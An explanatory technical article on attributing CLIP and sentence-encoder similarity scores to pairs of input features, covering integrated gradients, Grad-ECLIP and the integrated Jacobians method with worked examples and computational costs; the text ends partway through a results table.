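# Attributing CLIP and Other Dual-Encoder Similarity Scores to Pairs of Input Features

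## Dual encoders and what single-feature attributions leave out

A dual encoder is a machine-learning model with two separate networks, called encoders, that each turn one input into a vector, typically a list of a few hundred numbers. The model compares the two vectors and returns a single number for how well the inputs match. The best-known example is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021 and which scores how well a text fits an image. Dual encoders are widely used in semantic search, which finds the documents or pictures closest to a query. Developers also build CLIP-style image encoders into larger models that let users chat about pictures.

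The score alone does not show how it arose. Suppose CLIP assigns a high score to a photograph of a cat and a dog with the caption "a cat and a dog". The cat may have matched "cat" and the dog "dog", or two furry animals may have matched two animal words more loosely. Attribution methods try to settle such questions by dividing a model's output among parts of its input. Most of them assign a number to each part separately, so for a dual encoder they don't show which parts of one input matched which parts of the other.

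### How CLIP arrives at a score

Both of CLIP's encoders can be transformers, networks that pass a sequence of vectors, called tokens, through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention lets a token draw in information from other tokens. The computation attention requires grows with the square of the number of tokens, so using one token per pixel would take too much computation, as *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) explains. A Vision Transformer therefore cuts the image into non-overlapping square patches, and a linear map turns each patch into a token. An image of H × W pixels cut into patches of P × P pixels gives HW/P² patches, so a 224 × 224 image with 16 × 16 patches gives 196.

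Alongside the patches, the transformer processes a class token, which does not correspond to any part of the image. The class token gathers information from the patches as they pass through the layers, and its final state represents the whole image. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) took this design from transformers for text. CLIP applies one more linear map to the class token's final state. The patches' own final states are not used in the score, so a patch affects the score only through the information the class token has gathered from it.

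The text encoder works in much the same way. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. It lower-cases the text, splits it into words and word pieces from a vocabulary of 49,152, and puts a marker at each end. The closing marker serves the same purpose as the class token. Its state in the top layer, after normalization and a linear map, represents the text.

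The literature calls the resulting vectors embeddings. They have the same length and live in the same space, so the model can compare them directly. With *a* for the image, *b* for the text, and *g* and *h* for the two encoders, CLIP's similarity score is the cosine of the angle between the embeddings:

$$s(a,b)=\frac{g(a)\cdot h(b)}{\|g(a)\|\,\|h(b)\|}$$

The numerator is the dot product, which multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. The denominator removes the effect of the vectors' lengths. The score is 1 for embeddings that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

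Contrastive training gives these angles their meaning. Radford and colleagues collected 400 million image-text pairs from the internet and trained on batches of N = 32,768 pairs. For each batch, the model computes the cosine of every image with every text, which gives an N × N table. The N diagonal entries belong to real pairs, and the other N² − N, a little over a billion, belong to mismatched ones. The loss function treats each row as a classification problem in which the model must identify the right text for an image among all the texts in the batch. It treats each column as the same problem with images and texts swapped, then averages the two losses. Training thus raises the cosines of real pairs and lowers the rest.

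The researchers never told CLIP which word belongs to which image region. They deliberately trained it to predict which whole text goes with an image because that is easier than predicting the text's exact words. The loss depends only on the similarity scores, so training does not favor one internal arrangement over another that produces the same scores. We therefore have to examine the trained model to find out whether it matches nouns with the objects they name.

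Sentence encoders are the text-text counterpart of CLIP. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) runs two sentences through the same network, averages each sentence's output vectors into one embedding, and compares the embeddings by their cosine. Such a model is also called Siamese because both sides share their weights. A cross-encoder instead takes in both sentences together and can compare them word by word through attention, but it is far slower. To find the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences, it must process all 49,995,000 pairs, which Reimers and Gurevych estimate would take about 65 hours on one graphics processor. Their dual encoder computes the 10,000 embeddings in about 5 seconds and the cosines in about 0.01 seconds.

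The design that makes dual encoders fast also makes their scores harder to explain. A cross-encoder at least has attention weights between the words of one input and the words of the other, though whether they explain much is disputed. A dual encoder has no such weights, because each encoder compresses its input into a single embedding, and the two inputs are combined only in the final product of those embeddings.

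### Dividing an output among single features

The standard way to explain an output is feature attribution, which gives each input feature one number for its share. Integrated gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, is the method to know here, because the main method for dual encoders extends it. It needs a function F with a single number as output, an input x, and a reference input x′ that carries no information, such as a black image or, for text, embedding vectors of zeros. The attribution to feature i is

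$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha\,(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The attribution to feature i is the output's average sensitivity to that feature along the straight line from the reference to the input, multiplied by the feature's change between those two points. In practice, a computer averages over a finite number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 are usually enough to come within 5% of the integral.

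The gradient at the input is much easier to compute than gradients along a path, but it can miss a feature's contribution where the function is flat. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a small network whose output rises from 0 to 1 as its only feature goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. When the feature is 2, the gradient is zero, so a method that uses only this gradient would assign the feature nothing, even though it accounts for the entire rise in the output.

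Averaging over the whole path also secures a property called completeness:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x)=F(x)-F(x')$$

Completeness means that the attributions add up to the change in output between reference and input. If the output at the reference is close to zero, they add up to roughly the output itself. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness "grounds the meaning of the magnitude and sign of attributions". Without it, one can say little more than that an attribution of 3 is larger than an attribution of 2.

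The function F(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ illustrates both the method and a limitation of it. With the reference (0, 0) and the input (2, 3), the output rises from 0 to 6. On the path, the features are 2α and 3α. The sensitivity to x₁ is the current value of x₂, which is 3α and averages 1.5, so x₁ receives 2 × 1.5 = 3. The sensitivity to x₂ is 2α, which averages 1, so x₂ receives 3 × 1 = 3. The two attributions add up to 6, as they must.

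With the same reference and input, G(x₁, x₂) = 1.5x₁ + x₂ also outputs 6 and gives attributions of 3 and 3. The attributions therefore don't show that each feature contributes independently in G, whereas in F neither contributes anything unless the other is present. In their conclusion, Sundararajan and colleagues list interactions between input features among the things their work does not address.

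Completeness also allows more than one way to divide the output among the features. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with reference (0, 0) and input (1, 3), integrated gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value along the entire path and so determines the output. A method from game theory, which adds the features one at a time in every possible order and averages the resulting changes in output, gives each feature one half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for either result somewhat subjective. The central claim of a recent survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), is that every such method rests on choices, including the reference and the path, and that its attributions are meaningful only relative to those choices.

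### First-order maps for CLIP

Applying a method of this kind to CLIP means holding the caption fixed and treating the score as a function of the image alone. This gives a first-order attribution, with one number per image patch, which most papers display as a heat map.

Grad-ECLIP, by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Grad-ECLIP*, is a version built for CLIP's architecture. It starts from the last attention layer of the image encoder, where the class token's update is a weighted sum of vectors, one from each patch. Zhao and colleagues take the gradient of the similarity score with respect to this update, which gives a weight w_c for each of its channels c (its coordinates). The importance of patch i is then

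$$H_i=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c w_c\,\lambda_i\,v_{ic}\Big)$$

Here v_ic is channel c of the vector from patch i, and λ_i measures how strongly the class token attends to that patch. ReLU sets negative values to zero. For λ_i, Zhao and colleagues replace CLIP's attention weights, which concentrate on very few patches, with a softer version that rescales the underlying similarities to run from 0 to 1. The ReLU and the softer weights make the picture clearer, but they also mean that the H_i do not add up to the score. Grad-ECLIP therefore ranks the patches without dividing the score exactly among them. For a given image, the same computation with the closing marker in place of the class token gives one number per word.

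Zhao and colleagues show the result for a photograph with the text "A dog is playing with frisbee". The heat map highlights the regions that matter for the match with this sentence, and the words "dog" and "frisbee" score highest. They note that the two words correspond to the highlighted regions, but readers can see this only because they know what dogs and frisbees look like. The method computes a score for each patch with respect to the entire sentence and for each word with respect to the entire image, but no score for a pair such as the dog region and the word "dog".

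The map for a fixed caption and the map for a fixed image each account for the whole score, at least when the attribution method is complete, so the two maps don't split one total between them. The same happens in the product example above, where x₁ receives the full 6 if x₂ is held at 3, and x₂ receives the full 6 if x₁ is held at 2.

In *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions*, Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024) trace the problem to the form of the score. Each term in a dot product multiplies a value computed from one input by a value computed from the other, so a dual encoder's output depends on interactions between features and resembles F much more than G. In *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*, Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025) make the same argument for sentence encoders.

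### Two models with the same sums

Suppose that one could see how much each pair of region and word adds to a score. Take the photograph of a cat and a dog, ignore everything except the two animals and the two nouns, and imagine two models that both give the caption a score of 0.4. In the first model the contributions are:

| | "cat" | "dog" | sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat region | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
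| dog region | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| sum | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

In the second they are:

| | "cat" | "dog" | sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat region | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| dog region | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| sum | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

A complete first-order method gives only the row and column sums. With the caption fixed, integrated gradients gives each region its row sum, provided the reference caption adds nothing to the score. With the image fixed, it gives each word its column sum, provided the reference image adds nothing to the score. All these sums are 0.2 in both models, so the models have identical heat maps and word weights, even though the first matches the cat with "cat" and the dog with "dog" and the second matches the cat with "dog" and the dog with "cat".

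The two models would behave differently in use. If someone cropped the photograph to the cat and cut the caption to "cat", and the contributions stayed the same, the first model would give 0.2 and the second 0, and a search for "cat" with the second model would return dogs. Contrastive training would probably prevent such a complete swap, because many captions mention only one animal. A more likely failure is a model with 0.1 in all four cells, which responds to animals and to animal words without distinguishing cats from dogs. Its margins are also 0.2, as are those of a model with 0.3 on the diagonal and −0.1 off it, in which mismatched pairs lower the score.

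Fixing the row and column sums of a two-by-two table leaves one number free. *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a CLIP model with 196 image patches and a text of 30 tokens, which makes 5,880 patch-token pairs. Here the row and column sums fix 225 independent quantities and leave 5,655 free. Baniecki and colleagues prove that one can always collapse their pairwise explanations into first-order ones. However, no calculation can recover the individual pair values from the row and column sums alone.

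### Scoring one word by itself

To find which region goes with "dog", people often give CLIP the text "dog" and make an ordinary heat map. This is a sensible way of using CLIP to locate a dog in the picture, but the map explains the score for the text "dog" rather than the score for the caption.

The text encoder maps "dog" to one embedding and "a cat and a dog" to another, and the scores of the parts need not add up to the score of the whole. They don't add up even in a simple case. Suppose the embeddings of "cat" and "dog" are perpendicular vectors of length 1, and the caption and the photograph both have the sum of the two, rescaled to length 1, as their embedding. The caption then scores 1 with the photograph, while each word alone scores about 0.71, for a total of 1.41. The words do not influence each other in this example, so the mismatch comes entirely from the rescaling in the cosine.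 In a transformer, the words also influence each other, so "dog" presumably contributes something very different after "hot" than after "brown".

Evidence from Zhao and colleagues partly supports the reply. They compared heat maps for two-word phrases with the sum of the maps for the individual words. For phrases that fit the image, the cosine similarity between the two was 0.975 for adjective-noun phrases and 0.981 for verb-noun phrases, so adding the word maps comes close to reproducing the map of a short phrase. However, cosine similarity is a fairly lenient measure. It ignores the overall size of the maps, and taking the larger of the two word values at each location did nearly as well (0.962 and 0.974), even though this does not divide anything between the words. Multiplying the maps did much worse, so the measure does distinguish between some ways of combining them. The phrases also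 had only two words, while a caption may have ten or twenty.

One of their examples suggests the opposite. For an image with three toys, the map for the word "toy" alone highlights all three. When the text also includes a color adjective, the map singles out the correct toy. Someone who tested only the noun would conclude that "toy" corresponds to three regions, which is true for the noun alone but misleading for the full phrase.

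A better variant makes one map with the full caption and another with the word removed or blanked out, then subtracts the second from the first. The difference measures how much each patch's contribution depends on the presence of that word. This assigns a number to each pair of patch and word, so it is no longer first-order attribution.

### What a pairwise method has to deliver

An interaction attribution assigns a number A_ij to each pair of a feature i from one input and a feature j from the other. Together these numbers form the attribution matrix, with patches as rows, say, and words as columns. The requirement carried over from single features is completeness:

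$$\sum_i\sum_j A_{ij}=s(a,b)$$

or, where that is not attainable, that the sum equal some stated part of the score. The qualification matters because a score can include amounts that belong to no pair of patch and word. Moeller and colleagues first take out what remains when a reference input replaces the image, the text or both, and divide the rest. Baniecki and colleagues keep more in the account: a constant, one number for every single token, and one for every pair, including pairs of two patches or two words. In their example this raises the number of pairs from 5,880 to 25,425.

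In such a matrix, the column for "dog" is a heat map for that word in the context of this caption. Summing the columns of a phrase gives a map for the phrase, and summing all the columns recovers a first-order map. For sentence encoders, the matrix pairs words with words. Opitz and colleagues show one for two sentences with a similarity of 0.618, and its entries sum to that score with an error of 0.001.

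Still, a correct total is a weak test. Both tables for the cat and the dog add up to 0.4, but at most one of them can describe a given model. Determining the individual cells requires information beyond the sum, and for a differentiable dual encoder, the derivatives of the two encoders can provide it.

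## Integrated Jacobians: deriving and computing the attribution matrix

Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023) showed in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders* how to compute an attribution matrix from these derivatives when both inputs are sentences. Lucas Möller (also spelled Moeller) and colleagues then generalized the method to any differentiable dual encoder, including CLIP. The method is usually called integrated Jacobians, after the matrices it computes, though some papers call it XCLIP or exCLIP.

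Integrating a function's derivative gives the change in the function. The derivation relies on this fact twice, once for the image and once for the text.

### Isolating the part of the score that needs both inputs

The score is a dot product, f(a,b) = g(a)·h(b), where *a* is the image and *b* is the text. If the model uses the cosine, g and h include the final rescaling to length 1, so their dot product is the cosine. Moeller and colleagues use a black image, r_a, and a sequence of padding tokens, r_b, as reference inputs. Padding tokens are meaningless tokens that software adds to bring texts to the same length.

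The derivation starts from a combination of four scores:

$$D=f(a,b)-f(r_a,b)-f(a,r_b)+f(r_a,r_b)$$

Suppose a photograph scores 0.40 with its caption and 0.05 with the padding, while the black image scores 0.06 with the caption and 0.03 with the padding. Replacing the black image with the photograph raises the score by 0.34 when the text is the caption, and by 0.02 when it is the padding. The difference, D = 0.32, is the part of the rise that depends on this caption. Replacing the padding with the caption gives the same D, since this raises the score by 0.35 for the photograph and 0.03 for the black image. Statisticians compute the interaction effect in a two-by-two experiment the same way.

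If the references carried no information, the last three scores would be zero and D would equal the score. These scores often aren't zero. For example, Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2024) found in *Approximate Attributions for Off-the-Shelf Siamese Transformers* that the two references closely resemble each other in unmodified sentence encoders, so f(r_a,r_b) is close to 1. The attribution matrix divides up D, even when D differs from the score.

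### Turning four scores into a matrix

Imagine at first that the image and the text each consist of a single number, x and y. With y fixed, the change in f as x goes from r_a to a is the integral of its derivative with respect to x. D is the amount by which this change itself changes as y goes from r_b to b, so a second integral, over y, gives

$$D=\int_{r_b}^{b}\int_{r_a}^{a}\frac{\partial^2 f(x,y)}{\partial x\,\partial y}\,dx\,dy$$

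The mixed second derivative inside the integral measures how much the sensitivity to x depends on y. It is 0 everywhere for f = x + y, because x has the same effect whatever y is, and 1 everywhere for f = xy. The attributions therefore exclude anything that one input adds to the score regardless of the other.

Real inputs have many features, and each pair of an image feature i and a text feature j then has a term of its own:

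$$D=\sum_i\sum_j\int_{r_b}^{b}\int_{r_a}^{a}\frac{\partial^2 f(x,y)}{\partial x_i\,\partial y_j}\,dx_i\,dy_j$$

This already has the form of an attribution matrix, and it holds for any sufficiently smooth model with two inputs. But computing it directly would require second derivatives at every pair of points, one between r_a and a and the other between r_b and b. With 50 points for each input, that is 2,500 pairs.

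Dual encoders allow a much cheaper calculation. Their score is a sum over the coordinates k of the embeddings, f(x,y) = Σ_k g_k(x) h_k(y), and g_k does not involve the text, nor h_k the image. The mixed derivative of each term is therefore a product of two ordinary first derivatives, one from each encoder, and the double integral becomes a product of two single integrals:

$$D=\sum_i\sum_j\sum_k\left(\int_{r_a}^{a}\frac{\partial g_k(x)}{\partial x_i}\,dx_i\right)\left(\int_{r_b}^{b}\frac{\partial h_k(y)}{\partial y_j}\,dy_j\right)$$

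This step fails for a cross-encoder, because the vectors it computes for the image also depend on the text. Even if its output were a dot product, each term would have the form g_k(x,y) h_k(x,y). By the product rule, the mixed derivative of that term is a sum of four products, three of which are zero in a dual encoder. The fourth is the image derivative of g_k times the text derivative of h_k, and in a cross-encoder each of these factors depends on both inputs. The integral over the image therefore depends on the text, so the two integrals do not separate.

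What remains is to choose the paths. Like integrated gradients, the method moves along a straight line from each reference to the input, x(α) = r_a + α(a − r_a), with α going from 0 to 1. Along this line, feature i changes at the constant rate (a − r_a)_i, which one can take out of the integral:

$$\int_{r_a}^{a}\frac{\partial g_k(x)}{\partial x_i}\,dx_i=(a-r_a)_i\int_0^1\frac{\partial g_k(x(\alpha))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha=(a-r_a)_i\,(J_a)_{ki}$$

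The Jacobian of an encoder is the table of its derivatives, with a row for each embedding coordinate and a column for each input feature. J_a is the average of the image encoder's Jacobian along the line, hence the name integrated Jacobian. J_b is its counterpart for the text. Summing over k multiplies the two matrices, and the entry for the pair (i, j) is

$$A_{ij}=(a-r_a)_i\,\big(J_a^{\top}J_b\big)_{ij}\,(b-r_b)_j$$

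The entries add up to D, apart from the error of averaging over a finite number of points. A different path would not change this total but could divide it differently among the pairs.

### The matrix as a table of dot products

There is a simpler way to look at the result. Collect everything in A_ij that comes from the image into one vector and everything that comes from the text into another:

$$p_i=(a-r_a)_i\,(J_a)_{\cdot i}\qquad q_j=(b-r_b)_j\,(J_b)_{\cdot j}\qquad A_{ij}=p_i\cdot q_j$$

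Here (J_a)_·i is column i of the integrated Jacobian. The vectors p_i and q_j are the contribution vectors of their features, and each has the same number of entries as the embeddings. The image's contribution vectors add up to g(a) − g(r_a), the photograph's embedding minus the black image's, and the text's contribution vectors add up to h(b) − h(r_b).

In this form one can check completeness without any double integral. The sum of all the products p_i · q_j is the dot product of the two sums:

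$$\sum_i\sum_j p_i\cdot q_j=\big(g(a)-g(r_a)\big)\cdot\big(h(b)-h(r_b)\big)$$

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives the four scores in D.

Coordinate k of p_i is the attribution that integrated gradients would assign to feature i when explaining coordinate k of the image embedding. Integrated Jacobians therefore apply ordinary integrated gradients separately to each coordinate of each embedding, then take a dot product. Moeller and colleagues describe their attributions as "second-order" in the sense that two first-order splits, one of each embedding, are multiplied together. The method doesn't examine how the network curves, since the second derivative disappeared when the integrals separated.

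Summing each row of the attribution matrix leads back to ordinary integrated gradients. Row i sums to p_i · h(b) − p_i · h(r_b), where the first term is patch i's integrated-gradients attribution with the caption and the second is the same attribution with padding in place of the caption. If padding produces a blank map, the row sums are the usual heat map for the whole caption. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026), which uses the method on CLIP, describes integrated gradients as "not applicable to dual encoders". That is true of dividing the score among pairs, but integrated gradients can still attribute the score for a given caption to individual patches.

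The contribution vectors p_i depend only on the image, so we can compute them once and reuse them for every caption we compare with it. For a given image, the heat map for "dog" differs between "hot dog" and "brown dog" only because the word's contribution vector q_j differs.

A_ij is large if both contribution vectors are long and point in similar directions. It is zero if they are perpendicular and negative if they point in opposing directions, in which case the pair lowers the score. A patch can therefore strongly affect the image embedding and still have entries near zero for most words.

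The variant that subtracts a heat map without a given word from a heat map with it has the same form, at least if integrated gradients produces both maps. The difference for patch i is p_i · (h(b) − h(b′)), where b′ is the caption without the word, so h(b) − h(b′) replaces the word's contribution vector. However, these differences generally do not add up to the caption's embedding. If "hot" and "dog" jointly produce some part of the embedding, deleting either word removes that part, so the sum counts it twice. Integrated Jacobians count it once but must divide it between the two words.

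### Linear encoders, and an encoder that multiplies

This small example uses linear encoders, the best case for the method. The references are zero, and each input has two features. The image encoder computes g(a) = (a₁ − a₂, a₂), and the text encoder returns its input unchanged, h(b) = (b₁, b₂). For a = (2, 1) and b = (1, 3), the embeddings are (1, 1) and (1, 3), so the score is 4.

A linear function has the same Jacobian everywhere. Averaging along the line therefore changes nothing, and a single step gives the exact result. The contribution vectors are p₁ = (2, 0) and p₂ = (−1, 1) for the image, and q₁ = (1, 0) and q₂ = (0, 3) for the text. Their dot products are:

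| | b₁ | b₂ | sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| a₂ | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| sum | 1 | 3 | 4 |

A first-order map would give both image features the same value, 2, but the matrix shows how their contributions differ. The first feature's contribution comes entirely from its match with b₁, whereas the second feature matches b₂ strongly and its pairing with b₁ lowers the score. The row sums also predict the effect of removing a feature. Setting a₁ to zero lowers the score from 4 to 2, a drop equal to its row sum.

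This last property fails when two features of the same input interact. For example, an image encoder could multiply its two features, g(a) = a₁a₂, and a text encoder could have a single feature, h(b) = b, so that both embeddings are single numbers. If the references are zero and the inputs are a = (1, 1) and b = 2, the score is 1 × 1 × 2 = 2.

The derivative of g with respect to a₁ is a₂, and the derivative with respect to a₂ is a₁. On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both features equal α, so both derivatives rise from 0 to 1 and average ½. The contribution vectors are p₁ = ½ and p₂ = ½ for the image and q = 2 for the text. The attribution matrix has two entries, A₁₁ = 1 and A₂₁ = 1, which add up to 2, as they should.

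But setting either image feature to zero makes the score zero. An encoder that computes the average, g(a) = (a₁ + a₂)/2, has the same score and the same two attributions, yet removing one of its features lowers the score only to 1. The attribution matrix could therefore be the same for a network that recognizes a bicycle only when both wheels are present and for one in which each wheel contributes half the score.

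The reason is that the mixed derivative always pairs an image feature with a text feature. A joint effect of two image features has no cell of its own, so integrated gradients divides it between the cells of the individual features, not necessarily equally. For g(a) = a₁²a₂ at the same point, the average derivatives are ⅔ and ⅓, and the score of 2 splits into 4/3 and 2/3, even though the score is still zero if either feature is zero. I would treat such a split as a convention of the method rather than a finding about the encoder.

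The multiplying encoder also shows why the number of steps matters. Moeller and colleagues replace the integral with an average over N points, α = 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1. These points lie slightly too close to the input on average, so in this example the attributions sum to 2(N + 1)/N instead of the true score of 2. The total is 2.04 with 50 steps, 2.2 with 10, and 4 with a single step, which some researchers use as a method in its own right. Using the midpoint of each interval would remove the error here, but not in general.

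### Running it on a transformer

In a transformer, each patch or token is a vector of several hundred numbers at every layer. The features i and j in the formulas are these individual numbers, and a patch's contribution vector is the sum of the contribution vectors of all its numbers. One can apply the method to the input or to the vectors at a hidden layer, treating the rest of the network as the encoder. Moeller and colleagues mostly use the second-to-last hidden layer, since going back to the input takes far more computation. At a hidden layer, the straight line runs between the vectors that the reference and the input produce there.

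For the image, the computation goes as follows:

1. Run the black image up to the chosen layer and save the vectors of its patches.
2. Run the photograph up to the same layer. Replace its vectors with N mixtures of the saved vectors and its own, from mostly black image to all photograph, and send these through the remaining layers as a batch of N images.
3. For each coordinate of the embedding, run a backward pass to the chosen layer. A backward pass starts from one number and computes its derivatives with respect to everything that went into it, so it gives one row of the Jacobian at each of the N points.
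4. Average over the N points, multiply by the difference between the photograph's vectors and the black image's, and add up the results that belong to the same patch. This gives p_i for every patch.

The text goes through the same steps with its own encoder and reference. The matrix then contains the dot product of each p_i with each q_j.

Step 2 can be implemented with a hook, a function that libraries such as PyTorch let a user attach to a layer to change its output as the network runs. According to Moeller and colleagues, adapting the method to a new architecture takes one hook and no changes to the model's own code. They also say that N is the only setting to tune, but I think this understates how much the user decides, because the layer and the references also affect the result.

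Summing before multiplying in step 4 saves a good deal of memory. CLIP's ViT-B/16 model has 196 patches with 768 numbers each, and its text encoder uses 512 numbers per token. For a text of 12 tokens, a matrix with a cell for every pair of individual numbers would have about 925 million entries. Moeller and colleagues present the sum over these dimensions as the step that makes the result manageable. Because every entry is a dot product, one can sum first and store only 196 vectors for the image and 12 for the text, without ever building the large matrix.

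The output is then a block of 14 × 14 × 12 numbers, one for each combination of a patch position and a token. Adding up the three 14 × 14 layers for the words "a brown dog" gives a heat map of which part of the photograph goes with that phrase. Adding up the patches in a selected rectangle of the image instead gives one number per token. The values of the phrase's heat map inside a rectangle have the same total as the rectangle's attributions to the words of that phrase. The accompanying Python package, *exCLIP*, available on PyPI, displays both kinds of selection, with positive values in red and negative values in blue.

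The heat map may omit part of the attribution. At a hidden layer, the class token already contains information from the patches. If the interpolation includes the class token, the token also gets a contribution vector, but the heat map can't show it because the token has no position in the image. The patch contributions then sum to D minus the class token's share.

Comparing the sum of all attributions with D, which is computed from only four scores, shows how accurate the integration is. The examples in Möller and colleagues' GitHub repository list the predicted score, the sum of the attributions and the difference between them. The number of steps needed for a given accuracy depends on the model and the layer. In one 12-layer sentence encoder, Möller and colleagues (2023) came within about 0.005 of the score with 50 steps at layer nine but needed 1,000 steps for a similarly small error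 at layer seven.

### What it costs

Step 3 takes the most computation. One backward pass gives the derivatives of a single embedding coordinate, and a ViT-B/16 embedding has 512 coordinates. With N = 50, a full integrated Jacobian therefore takes 50 × 512 = 25,600 backward passes for the image and as many for the text, or 51,200 in total. A first-order map from integrated gradients with the same number of steps takes 50 backward passes.

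Möller and colleagues give a much lower figure for the sentence encoders of N/B forward and backward passes, where B is the number of interpolated inputs in each batch. This formula includes the interpolation steps but not the embedding coordinates. If all 50 steps fit in one batch, the computation takes one forward pass but still needs 512 backward passes, each covering 50 inputs.

The total is more manageable than it looks, because each backward pass only needs to reach the chosen layer. If that is the second-last hidden layer, the pass skips most of the network. The passes are also independent, so graphics processors can run them in parallel. An image's contribution vectors can be reused for every caption, so the image's half only has to be computed once. For a large search index, storage may become the bigger obstacle, because an image's 196 contribution vectors take up 196 times the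 space of its embedding.

### A single heat map needs far fewer passes

Often one wants only the heat map for a particular phrase. Let T be the set of its tokens and w the sum of their contribution vectors. The value of the heat map at patch feature i is

$$\sum_{j\in T}A_{ij}=p_i\cdot w=(a-r_a)_i\;\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{\partial}{\partial x_i}\Big[w\cdot g\big(x(\alpha_n)\big)\Big]$$

The expression in square brackets is a single number, the dot product of w with the embedding of an interpolated image. One backward pass from this number gives its derivatives with respect to all the features of all the patches. This operation is called a vector-Jacobian product because it computes the product of a vector and the Jacobian, without computing the Jacobian's rows one by one. The image side of the heat map therefore takes one backward pass per interpolation step, or 50 passes instead of 25,600.

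The heat map for a phrase in a caption is ordinary integrated gradients with w in place of the caption's embedding. Unlike the embedding of the phrase by itself, w reflects the phrase's role in this particular caption. The same shortcut works for a rectangle in the image. One sums the contribution vectors of its patches and runs integrated gradients on the text encoder, with that sum in place of the image's embedding.

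Computing w with backward passes alone would require the full integrated Jacobian of the text encoder, which again takes 25,600 passes, though through the encoder that needs less compute. Forward-mode differentiation avoids this. It follows a small change in selected inputs through the network and gives the resulting change in every embedding coordinate at once, whereas a backward pass starts at one output and works back. If the selected inputs are the phrase's tokens, each moving from its reference toward its actual value, one forward-mode pass per step is enough, and averaging over the 50 steps gives w. The complete heat map takes about 100 passes, counting both forward-mode and backward passes.

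The same trick reduces the number of passes needed to compute the full matrix for short captions. A 12-token caption needs 12 forward-mode passes per text step to find every q_j and 12 vector-Jacobian products per image step to compute the corresponding heat maps, for a total of 1,200 passes instead of 51,200. The reduction gets smaller as captions get longer, and the procedure doesn't produce the image's contribution vectors, so each new caption requires new passes through the image encoder.

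### Two images or two texts

The derivation also works for two inputs of the same kind. To compare two images, one uses the image encoder as both g and h. The attribution matrix then has an entry for every pairing of a patch in one image with a patch in the other, or 38,416 entries at 196 patches per image. Selecting an object in the first image produces a heat map over the second. Moeller and colleagues do this with CLIP, although CLIP's training loss compares images only with texts. Training therefore shapes the similarity score between two image embeddings only indirectly, and the attributions explain the score the model produces.

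For two texts, the matrix pairs each token in one with each token in the other. In one example from Möller and colleagues, two sentences about coffee have a similarity of 0.82. The matrix links "not" and "good" in one sentence to "bad" in the other, and "coffee" to "coffee". Its entries add up to the score with an error of about 0.001 after 500 steps. *Similar, but why?* (Opitz, Michail and colleagues, 2026) offers a toolkit that produces such matrices for unmodified text encoders with a few lines of code. With a multilingual encoder, the two texts can be in different languages.

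When both sides share an encoder and a reference, swapping the inputs transposes the matrix. If a sentence is compared with itself, the entry for tokens i and j is p_i · p_j, so the matrix is symmetric. Its diagonal entries are the squared lengths of the contribution vectors, so they can't be negative. Off-diagonal entries can be negative when two different words move the sentence's embedding in opposing directions.

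When a word consists of several tokens, adding up their entries preserves the total. In their analysis of parts of speech, Möller and colleagues average the entries instead. This keeps a word from ranking high merely because it has many tokens, but the word-level numbers no longer sum to the score.

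## When the attributions add up to the score: reference inputs, normalization and layers

The entries of the attribution matrix add up to D, the difference of four scores from which the derivation starts. The computed total can differ from the score a user wants explained for two reasons. Averaging over a finite number of points causes an integration error, which shrinks as the number of points grows. D also differs from that score because it includes scores that involve a reference input, and more computation does not reduce this difference.

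### Changing the model so that the references score zero

For sentence encoders, Möller and colleagues closed this gap by changing the model. They needed a reference that scores zero with every text, including itself. An input that the encoder maps to the zero vector would work but is hard to find. With cosine similarity, no such reference can exist, because every embedding is scaled to length 1 and so every input scores 1 with itself.

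They instead take an arbitrary reference, a row of padding tokens as long as the input, and subtract its embedding from the input's embedding. If e′ is the original encoder, the adjusted one is e(a) = e′(a) − e′(r_a), which maps the reference to zero. The cosine is undefined for a vector of length zero, so they also replace it with the dot product. Multiplying out the new score gives

$$e(a)\cdot e(b)=e'(a)\cdot e'(b)-e'(r_a)\cdot e'(b)-e'(a)\cdot e'(r_b)+e'(r_a)\cdot e'(r_b)$$

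The right-hand side is D for the original encoder with a dot product. The subtracted embeddings are constants, so their derivatives are zero and the shift leaves the attribution matrix unchanged. The shift does change the model's output, which now equals the sum of the matrix's entries.

This number is not the similarity the encoder learned to produce, so the adjusted model needs further training. Möller and colleagues fine-tuned several encoders for five epochs on the STS benchmark, a collection of sentence pairs with human similarity ratings. They then measured how well the scores ranked unseen pairs, using Spearman correlation with the human ratings (multiplied by 100 here):

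| Starting model | standard, cosine | adjusted, cosine | adjusted, dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-MPNet | 87.6 | 85.9 | 82.6 |
| S-distilRoBERTa | 86.3 | 85.7 | 80.7 |
| MPNet | 86.3 | 85.1 | 80.4 |
| distilRoBERTa | 84.6 | 80.4 | 73.4 |
| RoBERTa | 86.1 | 77.7 | 68.8 |

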